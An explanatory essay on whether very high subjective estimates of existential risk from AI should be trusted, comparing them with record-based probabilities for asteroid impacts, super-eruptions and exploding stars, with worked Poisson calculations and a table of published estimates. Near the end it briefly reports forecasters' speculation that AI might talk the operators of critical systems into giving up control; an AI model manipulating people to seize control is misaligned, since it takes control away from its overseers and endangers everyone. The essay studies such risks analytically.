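# Should very high estimates of existential risk be dismissed? Recorded frequencies and subjective judgement

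## The question, the published estimates and two meanings of probability

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. No such event has ever happened, but philosophers, astronomers and engineers have been publishing probabilities for one since at least the 1990s. Many of these estimates are high, such as one in six or a half, and a few are close to certainty. For some possible causes, such as asteroid impacts and great volcanic eruptions, scientists can compute a frequency from traces of past events on Earth and in the sky. For others, especially artificial intelligence (AI), there are no past events to count, so the estimate is somebody's judgement. Specialists in risk have long argued about whether to believe very high estimates of this second kind, and the argument reached the newspapers in September 2026.

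On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A day later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and he later called the risk from present models low, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

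The same day, the BBC programme Newsnight put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. Hinton replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026). On CNN in August, he had offered 10% to 20% and added that anybody who estimates such things "is really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

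In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) asked, in effect, why anyone should state a number if it is a wild guess. Most people who hear "10%" from an alignment lead take it for an expert estimate, he wrote, yet nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no established field has a track record of predicting one. Other critics disputed the reasoning behind such numbers rather than the practice of giving them. Optimists cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* pointed out that most feared disasters, such as the Y2K bug, never came because people fixed the problem in time, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) made a narrower argument in October, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make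 mathematicians obsolete?* He argued that programs that already propose and test changes to themselves do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. His argument bears on Coxon's warning, which was about self-improving systems.

Even so, higher estimates followed. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big AI laboratories. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Another, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade concedes that its sample is not representative, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

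### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Hubinger was talking about the death of every human being. Many of the figures that journalists set beside his are about something else.

The wider notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that arose on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorted such disasters into four classes, and only one of them, "bangs", consists of sudden extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but can never develop further. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Oxford centre where Bostrom worked, compares such an outcome to a lifetime prison sentence or severe brain damage in an individual. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also qualify as an existential disaster,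 even if the population kept growing.

Extinction is a much stricter term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A disaster that killed billions or the collapse of civilisation would not count unless some further process also reached the survivors in every remote place. Forecasters sometimes use a slightly looser definition. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

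The same tournament used a milder category, global catastrophe, which it defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Even the Mongol conquests and the Black Death would not count, because each took decades to kill about a fifth of the people then alive.

Every extinction is an existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently rate extinction as the more probable. Global catastrophe overlaps with existential catastrophe, but neither category contains the other. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity and let the rest recover would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, while a bloodless and permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a large gap between the tournament's median expert estimates of 20% for global catastrophe and 6% for extinction by 2100.

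P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term is ambiguous. Scribner found that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### Estimates from 1996 to 2026

The table below gives the best-known estimates, with the outcome and period each covers. The older ones, which Michael Aird (2020) collected in a public database, come from the philosopher John Leslie, Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees, a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, and the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Aird had properly read Ord's book and the survey report but not the original works by Leslie, Rees and Bostrom, whose figures also appear in an earlier list by Beard and colleagues. All five sources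 predate the present generation of AI systems, so their figures reflect what thoughtful people believed then.

The wording of the entry for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) restates it with its condition. AI Impacts, a research group, conducted the surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) described the December 2024 survey, which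 AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026.

| Who and when | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 (history) | Human extinction | Five centuries | 30% or more |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 (history) | Existential catastrophe | None given | 25% or more |
| Martin Rees, 2003 (history) | Present civilisation does not survive | To the end of the century | 50% or more |
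| Oxford conference survey, 2008 (history) | Human extinction | Before 2100 | 19% (median) |
| Toby Ord, 2020 (history) | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | About 1 in 6 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | None given | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| AI researchers, 2023, other respondents | The same | 100 years | 5% (median), 14.4% (mean) |
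| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None given | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
| Dario Amodei, as quoted in 2025 | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given | 10% to 25% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None given | No figure; close to certainty |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | More than 10% |

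Almost no two rows measure the same thing. Rees gave the worst odds of the older group, but he was writing about the survival of present civilisation, which could collapse without humans going extinct. Amodei's phrase would also fit many disasters short of extinction. Even scholars confuse these outcomes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe of any kind by 2120.

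Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, and a conditional probability turns into an overall one only with the help of a second number:

P(doom) = P(doom if built) × P(built) + P(doom if not built) × P(not built)

Someone who gives a 95% chance of disaster if such a machine exists, but only a 50% chance that anyone builds it, arrives at a risk of about 48% from this source. People tend to quote the conditional figure without its condition. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95% without stating a condition, in a column ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner puts Yampolskiy at 99.99%, which cuts the implied chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.01%.

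Very little of Ord's one in six total comes from hazards that leave a record. He gave asteroids and comets about one chance in a million over the century, great volcanic eruptions one in 10,000, and natural pandemics another one in 10,000. These add up to about 0.02%. He put unaligned AI at about 10% and engineered pandemics at about 3%. So about 99.9% of the total is based on judgement about things that have never happened. Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as precise or completely objective, and said he meant them to show the right order of magnitude.

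The surveys look more reliable because they combine many people's answers, but their results depend on which average is reported and how the question is worded. In 2023 the median, or middle answer, was 5%, while the mean was about three times that because a minority gave very high answers. A reporter can therefore choose the figure that Suits the headline. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances in general, and others about the same outcome arising through human inability to control AI. The second is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet it drew higher answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, although no individual's were, since nobody saw both questions.

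By December 2024 the median on the general question had doubled to 10%. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 researchers, and about a tenth replied. Staff at the leading companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less at the conferences the group used to compile its list. A quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, which led the essayist Richard Hanania to conclude that the field "can't agree on anything". Agreement between estimates doesn't prove much either. Aird cautioned that many of the people in his database had probably seen or discussed one another's figures, and five estimates that come from the same conversation provide little more evidence than a single estimate.

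### From one year to a century

Differences of outcome have no arithmetical cure. Differences of period do, up to a point.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe in any one year, given survival until then, and suppose that p stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred of them in a row is (1 − p)^100. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the century is therefore

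1 − (1 − p)^100

If the annual risk p is 0.1%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% risk of extinction. Multiplying 0.1% by a hundred gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in years after extinction has already happened. Annual figures sound harmless because they don't show how the risk accumulates. Willard Wells's 2009 estimate of a 0.3% to 0.4% annual risk of extinction is nearly 30% a century in Aird's conversion.

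The formula can also be used to convert a probability P over n years into an annual probability of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Leslie's 30% covers five centuries, so it works out at 0.07% a year, or about 7% a century. That is less than half of Ord's one in six, and Leslie's estimate is for a narrower outcome.

The same conversion turns Hubinger's 10% in a decade into a little over 1% a year, and into 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, over a century. It would be unfair to attribute the 65% figure to him, because the formula assumes a constant yearly risk. That assumption is reasonable for asteroids, since the rate at which they strike barely changes in a century, but poor for a technology. If most of the danger falls in the few years when machines first overtake people, someone who says 10% for the decade might say 12% for the century, or 40% if he expects the machines to arrive after that decade. Without the estimator's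 own account of how the risk changes over time, the conversion is only a rough aid to comparison.

### Frequency and degree of belief

"Probability" has two established meanings, and people on both sides of the September dispute slid between them.

In one sense, a probability is a frequency, the share of a long run of comparable cases in which an event happens. A fair die shows a six in about one throw out of six. A body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, according to the figure Bostrom used. Somebody has to decide which past cases are comparable (statisticians call these the reference class), but after that, two people who count the same cases should get the same answer. In this sense, the phrase "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" is close to meaningless, because there is only one human history and no set of similar histories in which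 to count how often that happens.

In the other sense, a probability is a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability. It is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. A common way to define it is through betting. If someone regards £1 as the fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, that person's probability of rain is 10%. Such probabilities can be given for single events, and they can differ between people without anyone having made a mistake. If someone tosses a coin, covers it and lets one friend look, that friend's probability of heads becomes 0 or 1, while everyone else's probability for the same toss is still a half.

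The two senses of probability often give the same number. If someone knows how often an event happens and nothing else relevant, their degree of belief that it will happen should match that frequency. A count of craters, for example, can support a reasonable belief about the chance of an impact in the next century. Where no such count exists, a probability is only a degree of belief, and the rules of probability constrain it little. They rule out giving extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, but they allow an estimate of 0.01% as well as one of 99.9%.

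Bostrom used the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, to show how much the two senses of probability can differ. Before the test, there was some concern that the explosion might start a runaway reaction and "ignite" the atmosphere, which would have ended life on Earth. Physicists now know that this was physically impossible. Even if the test had been repeated a thousand times, the atmosphere would never have ignited, so the probability as a frequency was zero. Bostrom nevertheless counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. He argued that a risk exists if people with the knowledge of the time should give the bad outcome some subjective probability, even if it later turns out that nothing bad could have happened. He added that decisions have to be based on this subjective sense.

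He seems right about that, at least as a point about decisions. But the example supports high estimates less than it may seem to. The air in New Mexico could not have ignited, and the physicists simply did not know that yet. A large subjective probability can likewise reflect ignorance and reveal little about the hazard itself. Hubinger's 10% may be how one informed man divides his belief between alignment being easy enough for every world like this one to survive and being so hard that nearly all of them perish, rather than a claim that one in ten such worlds ends in disaster.

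### What it means to dismiss an estimate

Someone who tells the public to dismiss Hubinger's figure may mean that it is too high, that it carries no information, or that it should not guide policy. These claims need different evidence, so a good argument for one may not support the others.

A critic who calls the number too high is proposing a lower estimate of the same kind. In 2020, the researcher James Fodor replaced Ord's 10% for unaligned AI with 0.05%, which is 200 times lower. Such a critic needs ordinary reasons, such as a weak step in the argument for disaster or a safeguard that the estimator overlooked. The optimists' replies in September mostly gave reasons of this sort.

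A more radical claim is that the number carries no information. On this view 10% reports a mood, and the public would have learned just as much about AI if Hubinger had said 2% or 40%. Estimators' own remarks have sometimes supported the critics. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a figure of about 10% in 2019 and said, in a remark Aird recorded, that if asked a second time he would produce "all different numbers". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built the fullest version of this case. However, someone who holds that nobody can estimate the risk cannot consistently call it negligible, and those who make the argument do not always accept this. LeCun told the public that any guess is a wild one and also, as Scribner reports, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Fodor wrote that there was too little information for sensible estimates,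 and then gave his 0.05% to show how far he disagreed with Ord. Hinton does the same in the other direction when he says that nobody can estimate the risk and that 10% sounds about right.

The remaining claim is about what a government may do with the figure. Someone could believe that Hubinger is sincere and well informed, and even that 10% is about right, but still hold that a law needs grounds that citizens who do not share his judgement can examine. Someone could also think the exact figure does not matter because any number in the usual range would call for the same action. A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction should prompt very similar policies, since in either case the aim would be to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. A legislator who took that view could agree with the critics that 17% is far too high without changing how they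 vote.

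## How geological and astronomical records yield a probability

Ord's one in a million for asteroids and comets, unlike his 10% for AI, is a record-based estimate, meaning a probability computed from how often similar events appear in geological, astronomical or historical data. Astronomers have counted the bodies that could hit the Earth and worked out how often one does, which gives a probability for the coming century. People who distrust p(doom) figures can fairly cite this estimate as an example of a well-supported probability.

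### From a rate to a probability

Most record-based estimates use the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently of one another at an average rate r that stays constant. To find the chance of at least one event in t years, cut the period into n short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rt/n of containing an event, so the chance that all n pass quietly is (1 − rt/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this expression approaches exp(−rt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Therefore

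P(at least one event in t years) = 1 − exp(−rt)

An event that happens once in 10,000 years on average has a rate of 0.0001 a year, and its chance of happening in a given century is 1 − exp(−0.01), or 0.995%. For rare events, multiplying the rate by the number of years gives almost exactly the same answer, in this case 1%.

Under this model, the chance of an event in the next century does not depend on how long ago the last one was, so an event is never "overdue". Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, tested this on 2,541 intervals between volcanic eruptions, sorted into nine size classes. In every class, the intervals fitted the model's prediction of many short gaps and a few very long ones. Random events also bunch together more than people expect. Astronomers spotted four small asteroids shortly before they hit the Earth in 2024 and none in 2025,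 and the European Space Agency's *Newsletter January 2026* did not treat this as a change in the true rate. If the average is two a year, the model gives a 9% chance of exactly four and a 14% chance of none, so both years are consistent with an unchanged rate.

The formula is useful even when the record is empty. Suppose that T years have passed without a single event. The rate need not be zero, since a rare event can easily stay away for a while, but a high rate would make such a long silence surprising. At rate r, the chance of no events in T years is exp(−rT). Statisticians usually look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

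exp(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

If the rate were higher than 3/T, the probability of at least one event in time T would have been more than 95%. Statisticians therefore call 3/T the 95% upper limit on the rate.

Volcanologists measure eruptions on a magnitude scale on which each whole step means ten times as much erupted mass. *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Rougier, Sparks and colleagues, 2018) puts the largest eruption of the past 100,000 years, Toba in Indonesia, at magnitude 9.1. Geologists have found none of magnitude 9.5 or more in that period. Assuming they would have noticed one, the upper limit on the rate is three per 100,000 years, or about 0.3% a century. The true figure is probably far lower. Rougier and colleagues assumed that no explosive eruption can exceed 9.3, roughly the size of the biggest known from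 any period.

The upper limit on the rate of disasters falls only as the period without one grows longer. Ten years without a disaster from a new technology give a limit of 0.3 disasters a year, which rules out almost nothing. Some researchers apply the same bound to humanity's long survival, but they face the difficulty that only survivors can do the counting.

### Asteroids above one kilometre

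According to the Future of Humanity Institute, estimating the risk from asteroids requires the distribution of old craters, direct observation of the sky, and a model of the damage an impact would cause.

Crater counts work best on the Moon, where no rain or shifting crust erases the craters. Astronomers divide the number of craters above a given width by the age and area of the surface, then adjust for the Earth's larger size and stronger gravity to estimate how often bodies big enough to leave such craters hit the Earth. They make a separate estimate from telescope observations by multiplying the number of asteroids whose paths come near the Earth's by their average yearly chance of hitting it.

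NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reports that astronomers had found 874 near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and estimated that about 50 remained undiscovered. They had found 11,373 above 140 metres and estimated that about 14,000 remained. In February 2026 Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave a similar total of 25,000 and said that the agency had located about 40% of them (The Washington Times, 2026). Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed from how often a new survey detects ones already in the catalogue. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids in the survey are already catalogued, then about 95% of all large ones are probably known, with some correction for those that are unusually hard to see.

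These totals also show how numbers rise as size falls. There are an estimated 924 asteroids wider than a kilometre and about 25,400 wider than 140 metres, so reducing the minimum width by a factor of seven increases the count by a factor of 27. Over that range, the number of asteroids wider than a diameter D is roughly proportional to D^−1.7. Bostrom's figure of one impact per half a million years for bodies of a kilometre or more implies that those above 140 metres should hit about once in 18,000 years, provided that small and large asteroids follow similar orbits. Forecasters find this relation useful because small impacts are common enough to count, which gives them a good chance of noticing if the curve is badly wrong.

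The rate of one per half a million years gives 1 − exp(−100/500,000), or about one in 5,000, for an impact above a kilometre in an average century. The estimated risk for this century is about twenty times lower, because astronomers have traced the known asteroids' orbits forward. According to NASA, no known asteroid above 140 metres has a significant chance of hitting the Earth in the next hundred years. Nearly all the remaining risk from large asteroids therefore comes from the roughly 5% that remain undiscovered. Taking 5% of one in 5,000 gives one in 100,000, which is close to Ord's published figure of one in 120,000.

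An impact is not yet an extinction, so the calculation needs one more factor:

P(extinction from impact) = P(impact) × P(extinction if impact)

Nobody has ever seen a kilometre-sized object hit the Earth, so researchers use a damage model to estimate the effects. An asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the mass and, at the same speed, a thousand times the energy. From the energy, modellers estimate how much dust and soot would reach the upper atmosphere, how much sunlight they would block and how long harvests would fail. The asteroid behind the extinction of 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres across, and scholars disagree about whether even a repeat would kill every human.

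Ord estimates a one in 120,000 chance that such an impact will happen and a one in a million chance that one will happen and cause an existential catastrophe, which implies that about one such impact in eight would be that bad. That fraction is far less certain than the impact rate. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so even someone who thinks every such impact would kill everyone must put the risk from this source at no more than one in 120,000. The astronomical record therefore limits how much a poor judgement about the damage can distort the final estimate.

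### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers also publish an impact probability for each asteroid they cannot yet rule out. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* counted 2,221 of these among 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* explains that most are very small and have an impact probability far below 1%. In early 2025, the estimated probability for one of them was briefly much higher.

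On 27 December 2024, a survey telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, and astronomers soon found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It could have devastated a region but did not threaten humanity as a whole. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance of impact at 1.2% as of 27 January 2025 and 3.1% as of 18 February. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) called the 3.1% figure the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The chance for Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres wide, had reached almost 3% in 2004, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026). One night of new observations cut the figure for 2024 YR4 to 1.5%, and another cut it to 0.28%. By 23 February it was 0.004%, or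 one in 26,000.

The 3.1% estimate was not necessarily a mistake, because an event with a 3% chance should fail to happen about 97 times in 100. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the probability's rise and sudden fall as a well-understood pattern. After a few weeks of observation, many slightly different orbits still fit the measurements, and they spread the asteroid's possible positions in December 2032 along a strip of space. The impact probability is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covers. If the strip is a million kilometres long, the Earth, which is 12,700 kilometres wide, covers about 1.3% of it. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside it, the share rises to 3.2%, although nothing about the asteroid has changed. With more data, the strip shrinks until the Earth lies outside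 it, and the probability drops to almost nothing. If the asteroid had been on a collision course, the probability would have kept rising towards 100%.

For a while a collision with the Moon remained possible, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to recalculate its probability by hand. The paper describes the asteroid's possible positions in 2032 by a coordinate on a plane through the Earth. The best prediction was −269,000 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to pass through a stretch 2,630 kilometres long, centred about 9,800 kilometres from the best prediction. A bell curve centred on the best prediction, with that standard deviation, has about 4.2% of its area over this stretch, close to the published 4.3%.

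In February 2026, when the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground, the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice. De Wit and colleagues used the measurements to cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres. Their new best prediction was about 20,000 kilometres, or nearly 28 standard deviations, from the nearest edge of the stretch, so they ruled out an impact. NASA (2026) attributed the change to improved precision "rather than a shift in its orbital path".

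The asteroid's orbit already determined whether it would hit Earth. The 3.1% therefore reflected what astronomers knew in mid-February 2025, much as one half reflects what people know about a covered coin, and was not a frequency or a property of the rock. In that respect it was a degree of belief, like Hubinger's 10%. But it was calculated from the law of gravity and a list of measured positions, which leave very little room for personal opinion. ESA ran its own calculation, and its estimate peaked at 2.8%, compared with NASA's 3.1%. The method is also tested regularly. Before the Webb observations, astronomers had predicted the asteroid's position in the sky, and it appeared half a standard deviation from that point.

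### Supervolcanoes

To estimate the probability of future eruptions, volcanologists have to rely on the deposits that past eruptions left, many of which have eroded or lie buried.

Rougier and colleagues used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. If eruptions of a given size happen at a constant rate and geologists find all of them, a running total plotted against time should climb in a straight line. The actual totals climb steeply in recent times and much more slowly before that, because older eruptions are more likely to be missing from the record. For each size class, the team therefore kept only the period for which the record looked complete and divided the number of eruptions in it by its length. Most of the records they kept for eruptions below magnitude 7.5 came from the last 2,000 years. For larger eruptions, they used the full 100,000 years.

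Another, less obvious fault in the database is that recorded magnitudes cluster at whole numbers, which must be due to rounding. Rougier and colleagues therefore centred their size classes on the whole numbers, so that an eruption of 6.8 rounded to 7 would stay in the right class. Sheldrake and Caricchi (2017) had used the same version of the database but put the class boundaries at the whole numbers. They estimated that an eruption of magnitude 7 or more happens every 420 years. Rougier and colleagues estimated 1,200 years, and they suspect that the different boundaries explain part of the gap.

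A magnitude 8 eruption ejects a thousand billion tonnes of material, and volcanologists call an eruption of that size a super-eruption. Only four eruptions in the database fell between 7.5 and 8.5, while the trend in the smaller classes pointed to about three times as many. The team inferred that up to eight more had not yet been found. Its final model fits a smooth curve through all the classes, treats the recorded number around magnitude 8 as a minimum, and allows for one or two eruptions that volcanologists had wrongly placed in the class below. The model gives an average of one super-eruption every 17,000 years.

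Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer had estimated a much lower rate in 2004 from 42 eruptions over 36 million years. Papale, who published in the same year as Rougier and colleagues, used an overlapping database but went back more than two million years and deliberately did not correct for missing eruptions. He also used a slightly different size scale, the Volcanic Explosivity Index. The table converts each average interval into a chance per century with the Poisson formula.

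| Estimate | Record | Average interval between super-eruptions | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer | 36 million years | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 0.01% to 0.2% |
| Papale | Just over 2 million years, uncorrected | About 78,000 years | 0.13% |
| Rougier and colleagues | 100,000 years, corrected | 17,000 years (95% interval: 5,200 to 48,000) | 0.6% (0.2% to 1.9%) |

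Papale's figure lies outside the 95% interval of Rougier and colleagues. They disagree largely about how to interpret long gaps between recorded super-eruptions. Rougier and colleagues think these gaps suggest that some super-eruptions went unrecorded, since so many smaller eruptions clearly did. Papale warns that random events naturally leave long gaps, which researchers may mistake for missing data.

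But luck alone is a poor explanation for the shortage around magnitude 8. If the true rate were about twelve per 100,000 years, the Poisson model gives less than a 1% chance of four or fewer. So either eruptions are missing from the database, or volcanologists have underestimated the size of some, or the trend from the smaller classes does not continue that far. Fieldwork can help decide between these, because geologists can look for the deposits that about eight missing eruptions would have left.

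Like an asteroid impact, a super-eruption need not be an existential catastrophe. Humans survived the Toba super-eruption 73,000 years ago. Ord estimates the existential risk from volcanoes at one in 10,000 per century, while Rougier and colleagues estimate the chance of a super-eruption at 0.6% per century. Together, these estimates imply that only about one super-eruption in sixty would cause an existential catastrophe.

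### Exploding stars

A nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst could destroy much of the ozone layer and expose the Earth's surface to the Sun's ultraviolet light. To estimate the risk, astronomers observe how often such explosions happen in other galaxies, work out how close one would have to be to do serious harm, and calculate how often one should happen within that distance. Gamma-ray bursts shoot out in narrow beams, so astronomers count only those that would point at the Earth. They estimate about one harmful event every 250 to 500 million years, which is a probability of between one in 5 million and one in 2.5 million per century.

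A survey can lower the estimated probability of a nearby supernova, as it did for asteroid impacts, because astronomers can check whether any star within the dangerous distance is near the end of its life. They can learn how often stars explode by watching billions of others, without needing a disaster near Earth.

### What makes the method work

The Poisson formula gives a probability for any list of dated events, not only geological and astronomical ones. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published claims and found that researchers had extrapolated from past frequencies for nuclear wars as well as for asteroid impacts, super-eruptions and space weather. Whether a probability calculated this way is useful depends on the process that produced the dates.

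The rate of large events is much easier to estimate if the process that causes them also produces many small ones. A volcanologist who wants the rate of super-eruptions can study how quickly eruptions become rarer between magnitudes 5 and 7, instead of relying on the four largest cases. This works only if large eruptions are bigger versions of small ones, and volcanologists disagree about whether they are. Papale found that a single curve, a power law, fits explosive eruptions from modest to colossal, and concluded that similar mechanisms cause them all. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, got robust results up to magnitude 7, but when they extended their model past magnitude 8, it implied a maximum size well below that of known eruptions. They took this as a sign that different mechanisms operate above magnitude 7.

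The rate must also be about the same in the forecast period as it was in the period of the record. The laws of motion do not change, and the supply of near-Earth asteroids changes very slowly by human standards. The assumption of a steady rate is somewhat weaker for volcanoes. Rougier and colleagues point out that the 36-million-year record includes two long flare-ups, and that eruptions at high latitudes become more frequent when ice sheets melt. But they saw no evidence that the rate of the largest eruptions had changed during the 100,000 years their own record covers. Forecasting one century from a record that long requires little extrapolation, provided that nothing has recently changed the process.

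Finally, magma and asteroids do not react to predictions, although people may one day prevent an impact that astronomers have forecast. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by around 33 minutes, according to ESA. Deflecting one asteroid does not change the rate at which others approach, so a forecaster can allow for it separately. A prediction of nuclear war is much harder to handle, because it may lead the governments concerned either to negotiate or to build more missiles.

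Estimates can differ widely when a hazard lacks these features. Beard and colleagues cite a dispute over experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance that such work starts a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. Both sides used the same simple model, which combines the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that safeguards fail to contain it, yet their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. By comparison, the highest and lowest figures in the published ranges for super-eruptions differ by a factor of about 140. Yampolskiy applied the record-based approach to AI failures but did not derive a probability from it.

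## The view that estimates without records or tested theory should be set aside

AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no past frequency to measure, and no law of physics lets anyone calculate the chance of a first one. Many critics conclude that governments should ignore any probability people give for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made this case in the most detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They republished the essay in October 2026 because, they wrote, talk of p(doom) was driving public debate and policy more than ever, although the estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024.

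Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of existential risk, but not to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies. In the new preface, they say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally a good thing, and Narayanan advises a panel of AI experts at the Forecasting Research Institute. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. But most probabilities that people come across, such as the chance of rain, come from a method that somebody has checked, so readers naturally assume that a 10% chance of extinction does too.

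### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and a sceptic asks why. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three kinds of answer. The forecaster can use induction, pointing to how often similar events have happened, or deduction, working out the probability from a theory that both sides accept. The third option is to offer a subjective probability and ask the sceptic to trust it.

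Their example of deduction comes from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes, setting out to catch a thief, says his chance of success is exactly two-thirds. He can be so precise because he has worked out that the thief is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts and doesn't know which, so Holmes only has to count equally likely cases.

Theories about real people are rarely that good. Narayanan and Kapoor treat asteroids as an exception, because an impact is a purely physical event whose effects modellers can estimate partly from nuclear weapons test data. For AI, some researchers have tried to predict the computing power a human-level machine would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid model. Even if it were right, it would help predict only when such a machine might arrive, not whether people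 could control it.

A reader commenting under the essay raises another difficulty. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would intervene, and allow for deflection separately. Forecasters can't do this for AI, because there would be no AI without human activity, and a company that makes its system easier to control is improving a product as well as reducing a danger. Two forecasters who both say 10% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

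Without records or tested theory, the remaining reason to accept an estimate is trust in the people who made it. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is the 2022 forecasting tournament. The median AI expert there put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, the median was 0.38%. These differences remained after the participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The participants' written reasons contained little that an outsider could check. Some thought AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving up control, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources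 in space and leave the Earth alone.

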